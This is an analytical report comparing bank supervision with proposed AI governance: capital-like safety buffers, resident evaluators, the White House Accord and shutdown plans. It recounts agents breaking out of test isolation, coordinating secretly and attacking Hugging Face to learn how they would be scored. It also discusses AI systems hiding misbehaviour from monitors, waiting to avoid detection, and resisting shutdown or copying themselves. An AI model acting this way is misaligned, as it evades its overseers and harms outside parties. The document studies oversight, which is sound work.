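The guarantee halves the money the owners have at risk and leaves lenders little reason to check whether the investment is sensible. The guarantee might still be worthwhile if the country badly needed the chips and nobody else would finance them, but private investors were already spending heavily. Trout and colleagues cite projections of about $400 billion a year for AI infrastructure, which suggests that lack of finance was not the industry's main difficulty.

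A government can influence developers without promising anything, as the rescue of Continental Illinois influenced the creditors of other banks. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI in November 2025. Trout and colleagues doubt that any government can make such a refusal credible, because it would be under pressure to rescue an industry that much of the economy depended on. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released that same month, Altman had said he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He later said he meant only for catastrophes.

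Expecting government help could affect a developer's safety decisions as well as its borrowing. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $4 million by releasing a model early, at a 5% risk of an accident costing it $100 million. The expected cost is $5 million, so waiting is more profitable. If the developer believes the government would cover $40 million of the loss, its expected cost falls to $3 million and early release becomes more profitable. The help might be less obvious than a bailout, such as emergency services that the company never pays for or generous government contracts after the accident.

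Trout observes that the public might instead demand harsh regulation after an AI disaster, as it did after Three Mile Island. Developers that expected this would have another reason for caution. But they cannot be sure which response they would get, and a company might reasonably expect to be rescued if it were important enough and punished otherwise.

A government may have good reasons to keep a failed developer running. Hospitals or power companies might depend on its models, and its engineers might be best able to contain the damage. The government could preserve those services without rescuing the owners, either by imposing losses on owners and lenders, as in a bank bail-in, or by nationalizing the company, as Schneier and Sanders propose. If owners and lenders expected to lose their money in any rescue, they would have less reason to take risks in the hope of one. Neither measure would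 restore control over a system that nobody could switch off, even if the developer remained solvent.

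## 2026: Safety buffers and resident examiners proposed for AI laboratories

Liability and insurance mostly determine who pays for a loss, but bank regulators also have tools that act earlier. They make banks hold capital before anything goes wrong, and they station examiners at the largest banks to look for trouble. In 2026 a researcher worked out how capital requirements might apply to AI developers, and Anthropic began to copy the use of resident examiners. Both tools look more promising than insurance for preventing civilizational ruin, because neither depends on collecting money after a catastrophe. But they work only if somebody can tell how dangerous an AI system is and somebody can make its developer stop.

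### Mehta's three measures

Bank regulators distinguish between microprudential rules, which keep individual banks sound, and macroprudential rules, which deal with dangers that build up across many banks. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), Pranav Mehta argues that AI developers' safety policies resemble microprudential rules, and that macroprudential rules for AI are underdeveloped. For example, a trick that gets past one developer's safeguards may also work on its competitors' systems before any of them has finished its own review.

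His proposal covers the models that developers use inside their own companies. These are often more capable than the ones they sell, and few laws apply to them. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government office. The office would pass each report to a group of specialists who had agreed in advance how to respond. Three measures would determine how tightly to restrict each model.

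One measure estimates how much damage a model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely used system so far.

Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent red-teaming the model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. An hour counts for less if the testers work for the developer or can see little of the model's inner workings:

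weighted hours = hours × independence × access, added up over all the testers

Finally, an alignment robustness score from 0 to 1 measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta's appendix applies these measures to a hypothetical Model X, used by about 400 researchers inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 calculations. The best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, so its compute at risk is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the true figures might be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses the higher figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25. The uncertainty alone therefore puts Model X in his strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25, and this gives developers a reason to disclose more.

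Model X has also had less testing than its raw hours suggest.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75, but Model X has only 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The developer would therefore have to limit the model's network connections, stop it from sending code to production systems until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and let outsiders test it further. Mehta stresses that all his thresholds are illustrative.

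The weights favour laboratories that give testers more access. To supply the missing 412 hours, the national institute would have to test for 1,030 hours with its present access but only 412 with full access. However, hours measure effort rather than discoveries, and six people working 40 hours a week could log 412 hours in less than two weeks without finding anything. The robustness score is also weak, because a system that behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave could score close to 1.

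Compute at risk also depends on what counts as normal. If every new model were twice as autonomous as the last generation, the autonomy scores would stay the same, because the top of the scale would have moved too. A model with almost no reach scores almost nothing, however capable it is, so Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models. Model X, with an autonomy score of 0.85, would stay in the strictest tier only if that minimum were at least about 0.2, which is higher than the best estimate of its actual reach.

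### Whether the function can transfer without the form

Mehta borrows six tools from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The last column below shows what each tool relies on in banking.

| Bank tool | Mehta's version for AI | What the bank tool relies on |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and tighter limits for riskier models | Records of past losses |
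| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers | Comparable data on banks' size and links |
| Extra capital during lending booms | Tighter controls when AI is advancing quickly | Slow credit cycles, and losses that capital can absorb |
| Compulsory disclosure | Publication of computing use, test results and incidents | Investors who charge more for risk |
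| Living wills | Plans for retiring a model or shutting it down | An authority, funding, and a buyer or new owners |
| Expert staff at central banks | Government experts who can check developers' claims | Access and legal powers |

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison fails in four ways. An AI developer has no balance sheet of dangerous abilities for an auditor to check. No market continually reprices the risk it poses, as lenders do for a bank. AI abilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years, so supervisors have less time to think. And if the buffers fail, there is no lender of last resort. He also raises the objection that his ratios and tiers might give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work for banks. He answers that he is transferring the function of the bank rules rather than their form, and that he would test and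 correct the measures in a pilot scheme.

This is a fair answer for some of the tools. Regulators can identify the most important developers without a balance sheet, and several governments already employ experts who test AI models. Crude measures can also be useful. The 1988 capital accord used round numbers for its risk weights and was still better than having no common standard.

Capital is harder to transfer because it both gives a bank's owners a reason to avoid risk and absorbs losses. Mehta's buffers can do something like the first, because they make a risky model slower and more expensive to use, but they cannot absorb losses. A thousand hours of testing may prevent an accident, but the developer cannot draw on those hours to repair the damage if one happens.

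The same problem affects the comparison with the extra capital that banks build up during lending booms. Regulators can release that capital in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Mehta would tighten controls during a surge in AI abilities and relax them when progress slows, which might discourage developers from racing. But unlike bank capital, safety does not build up during the surge for anyone to use later.

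Disclosure would also have a weaker effect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays that Anthropic's shares, which now trade publicly, rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced new safety measures on 30 November. So investors may pay some attention to safety, though shares rise for many reasons. But shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, and a trader who correctly predicted human extinction could not profit from it. Share prices may therefore reflect the risk of an expensive accident, but they are a poor guide to the risk of civilizational ruin.

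Banks have also gamed their requirements. Many use their own models to estimate their risk-weighted assets, and some choose assumptions that lower the result. The latest Basel rules bar a bank from reporting less than 72.5% of the figure the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, which outside auditors would check. This would make cheating harder, but bank regulators can also compare a bank's estimates with the losses it later suffers. Mehta's pilot would run practice emergencies and time the responses. It could show that a report reached the right experts in an hour rather than a week, but not that 1,000 weighted hours of testing were enough to prevent a loss of control.

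One of Mehta's restrictions, cutting a model off from the internet, comes close to absorbing a loss. If the model misbehaves, the isolation can keep the damage small, as long as it holds.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep its AI agents isolated during a test of their hacking ability, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

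All three conditions held. Hugging Face was still in business and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it could still act to contain them. Outside researchers could examine what the agents had written. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident and how to anticipate others. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

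Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and admits that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. He thinks slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could barely act on their own. He compares using them to study alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

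The incident supports Christiano's argument that developers can learn before the first critical try. Engineers now know that agents can work together to defeat a particular kind of isolation, and they can test their fixes against the same behavior. Because the incident involved real systems, it is better evidence than a thought experiment.

But people learn from an incident only if they hear about it. The European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, yet LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be partly to blame. Both incidents came before the attack on Hugging Face, so other developers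 and regulators may have missed a chance to prepare.

Even a complete record of reports could mislead. Suppose two AI systems each try to break out of their tests 20 times, and monitors catch half of the weaker system's attempts but only one of the stronger system's. The record would contain ten incidents for the weaker system and one for the stronger, so the stronger system would look ten times as safe even though it misbehaves just as often. This danger may be near, since METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

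The incident also cannot show what more capable agents would have done. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation, and other developers might interpret the same events less pessimistically. More capable agents might have caused far more harm, as he says, or they might have realized that people would notice the attack and waited, leaving no incident to learn from.

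### How resident bank examiners work

Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that bank rules use substitutes such as capital and liquidity because, unlike smoke from a factory, a bank's risk of failing cannot be measured directly. Banks' balance sheets are hard for outsiders to understand, and some of their activities can grow very quickly, so a bank can obey every rule while becoming much riskier. Examiners see its internal records and look for practices that defeat the purpose of the rules, whether or not those practices break any.

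Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes that each of the largest American banks has a dedicated team of supervisors who monitor it continuously. The supervisors often discuss problems with the bank's managers, who usually comply even though most of what the supervisors tell them is not legally binding.

They comply partly because the regulator has legal powers. Under the American banking law of 1863, the main penalty for a national bank was closure, which was too drastic for most faults, so examiners often had little leverage. In 1966 Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices and, in some cases, remove officials, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. An AI regulator whose only power was to ban a model might face the same difficulty as the early examiners, because banning a model that many businesses depended on would also do great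 harm.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic promised to provide this access whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI promised to match it.

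Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The conflict is hard to avoid because a detail about how a company trains its models may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of a danger.

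On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly object to a removal.

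Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, about a possible evaluation.

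According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to having permanent inspectors at large banks. METR resembles those inspectors more in its access to information than in its powers.

| | Examiners at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A government agency | The company, with METR's agreement |
| What gives them access | The law | An agreement with the company |
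| What they can do about a danger | Ask the agency to issue orders, remove officials or impose fines | Tell the company and the public |

Publication can still embarrass a company into acting, and may inform customers, investors and legislators. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can favor lenient ones, as Anthropic has acknowledged. The Decoder describes an Anthropic proposal for legislation under which evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies, which would make them more like bank examiners.

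Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models improve. More staff could read more of the documents, but they would help less with a danger that nobody at the company had written down.

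### The White House Accord and a speed limit for AI

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The controls should prevent models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

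The Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies are supposed to agree on standards among themselves. This may be legally risky because they already face antitrust lawsuits accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development.

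Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes its five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
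4. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Suppose the next model takes 120 days to build, and each model after that takes half as long as the one before.

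| Wait before each new model may help | Time to build ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

With a 60-day wait, each model would take at least 60 days, however fast the work itself becomes, whereas without one developers could build any number of models within 240 days. The rule would therefore slow development most when it was accelerating most, as Mehta wants his buffers to do, but without anyone having to calculate an index first. The effect might be smaller in practice, because developers could let older models continue the work during the wait. The time would be useful only if people used it to find out whether the new model was dangerous.

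Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Most of the other measures are still promises or proposals.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does US federal law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR evaluators at Anthropic | In place since October | No |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised | No |
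| The Accord's controls and audits | Agreed by six companies | No |
| 14-day wait | Adopted by Anthropic | No |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed | No |
| Government power to block models | Proposed | No |
| Mehta's safety buffers | Proposed | No |

Some American states already require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's ideas. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans would have to join them.

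### Capture, inaction and the missing safety target

The people who write safety rules may have interests of their own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race when his company was winning it. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, says he thinks costly rules would let the leading companies shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

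Anthropic's restraint does seem to carry a commercial risk. Freedom Bunker reports that while Anthropic held back new frontier models in November, Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model in little more than a month. Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mehta also worries that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those it disliked, so he would limit by law how officials may use the information, let developers appeal to the courts, and make the regulator's powers expire unless legislators renewed them. These protections would also slow the regulator, which could matter in an emergency.

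Inspectors may also find a danger without anyone acting on it in time, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, even though its supervisors had legal authority to act. METR has no such authority. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that required audits and risk reports would have "teeth", because a company could satisfy the wording of the law without taking it seriously. He also thinks the developers have already stopped short of granting full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's plan to let the government block models would address part of this criticism, if Congress adopted it and officials were willing to use the power.

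Tarullo's more basic objection to bank supervision applies even to supervisors with ample powers. Congress has told regulators to keep banks safe and sound but has never specified how safe. Almost any bank failure can therefore look like a failure of supervision, and supervisors cannot easily tell beforehand how much to demand of banks. He suggests that supervisors preserve the balance between lending and safety that capital and liquidity rules already imply.

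AI evaluators do not have even that implied target. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", but people who agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin could disagree about whether that is very small. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful and how sure to be.

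A target alone would not be enough. Tarullo argues that agency leaders and Congress find it hard to monitor examiners, so the agencies give examiners detailed procedures, which can discourage the independent judgment that makes them useful. He thinks AI may eventually be the best way to improve bank supervision. Using AI to supervise AI developers would be riskier, because evaluators who relied on a company's model to read its documents would be trusting the system they were supposed to examine.

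### What is left after prevention fails

Some of these tools are still useful once an accident has begun, but only if other people and systems still work.

| Tool | At a failing bank | After an AI developer loses control of a system |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or safety buffer | Absorbs losses | Earlier tests cannot help. Isolation may contain the system |
| Resident examiners or evaluators | Help officials decide when to step in | Can raise the alarm and explain what happened |
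| Waiting period | No equivalent | Cannot help, though older models may still be trustworthy |
| Living will or shutdown plan | Guides a sale or bail-in | Guides an attempt to stop the system |

Shutdown plans deserve the most attention because, like living wills, they assume that prevention has failed. Mehta proposes that developers write plans for safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models, and he hopes that writing them would reveal hidden dependencies before an emergency. He notes that in 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitments to pause in its earlier safety policy with roadmaps and risk reports. He thinks this makes a formal plan more necessary.

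A living will, however, keeps a bank's services running under new owners or managers, while a shutdown plan has to stop the service. Selling a dangerous model would defeat that purpose. If hospitals relied on the model, the plan would need to provide a replacement, such as an older model or a competitor's. The replacement would not help if it had the same fault, which is one reason Mehta wants a central office to watch for weaknesses that several developers share.

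Living wills also depend on an authority that can take charge, such as the Bank of England. Mehta concedes that neither of the two American agencies in his scheme can currently compel developers to report AI incidents, let alone enforce a response. A legislature could give an agency those powers, but the agency would also need to know where the model was running and how to disconnect it.

Speed also matters more for AI than for banks. Regulators try to deal with a failing bank over a weekend, when the markets are closed, but AI systems can act at any hour. A developer that needs six hours to notice a loss of control, two to decide what to do and one to switch the system off takes nine hours to respond. That is fast enough to stop a system that needs a day to copy itself elsewhere, but not one that needs an hour. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week just to establish that its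 own agents were responsible.

Developers could practice shutting a system down while evaluators timed them. A drill might reveal that a backup server was still running or that the only person with the right password was on holiday. It would reveal less about an AI system that was trying to prevent its own shutdown. People who take over a bank do not face this problem, because the bank's computers do not resist them. If the AI system had already copied itself to machines outside the company, the developer could carry out its plan perfectly and still not end the danger. Other companies and governments would have to find the copies and disconnect them, using equipment they still controlled.
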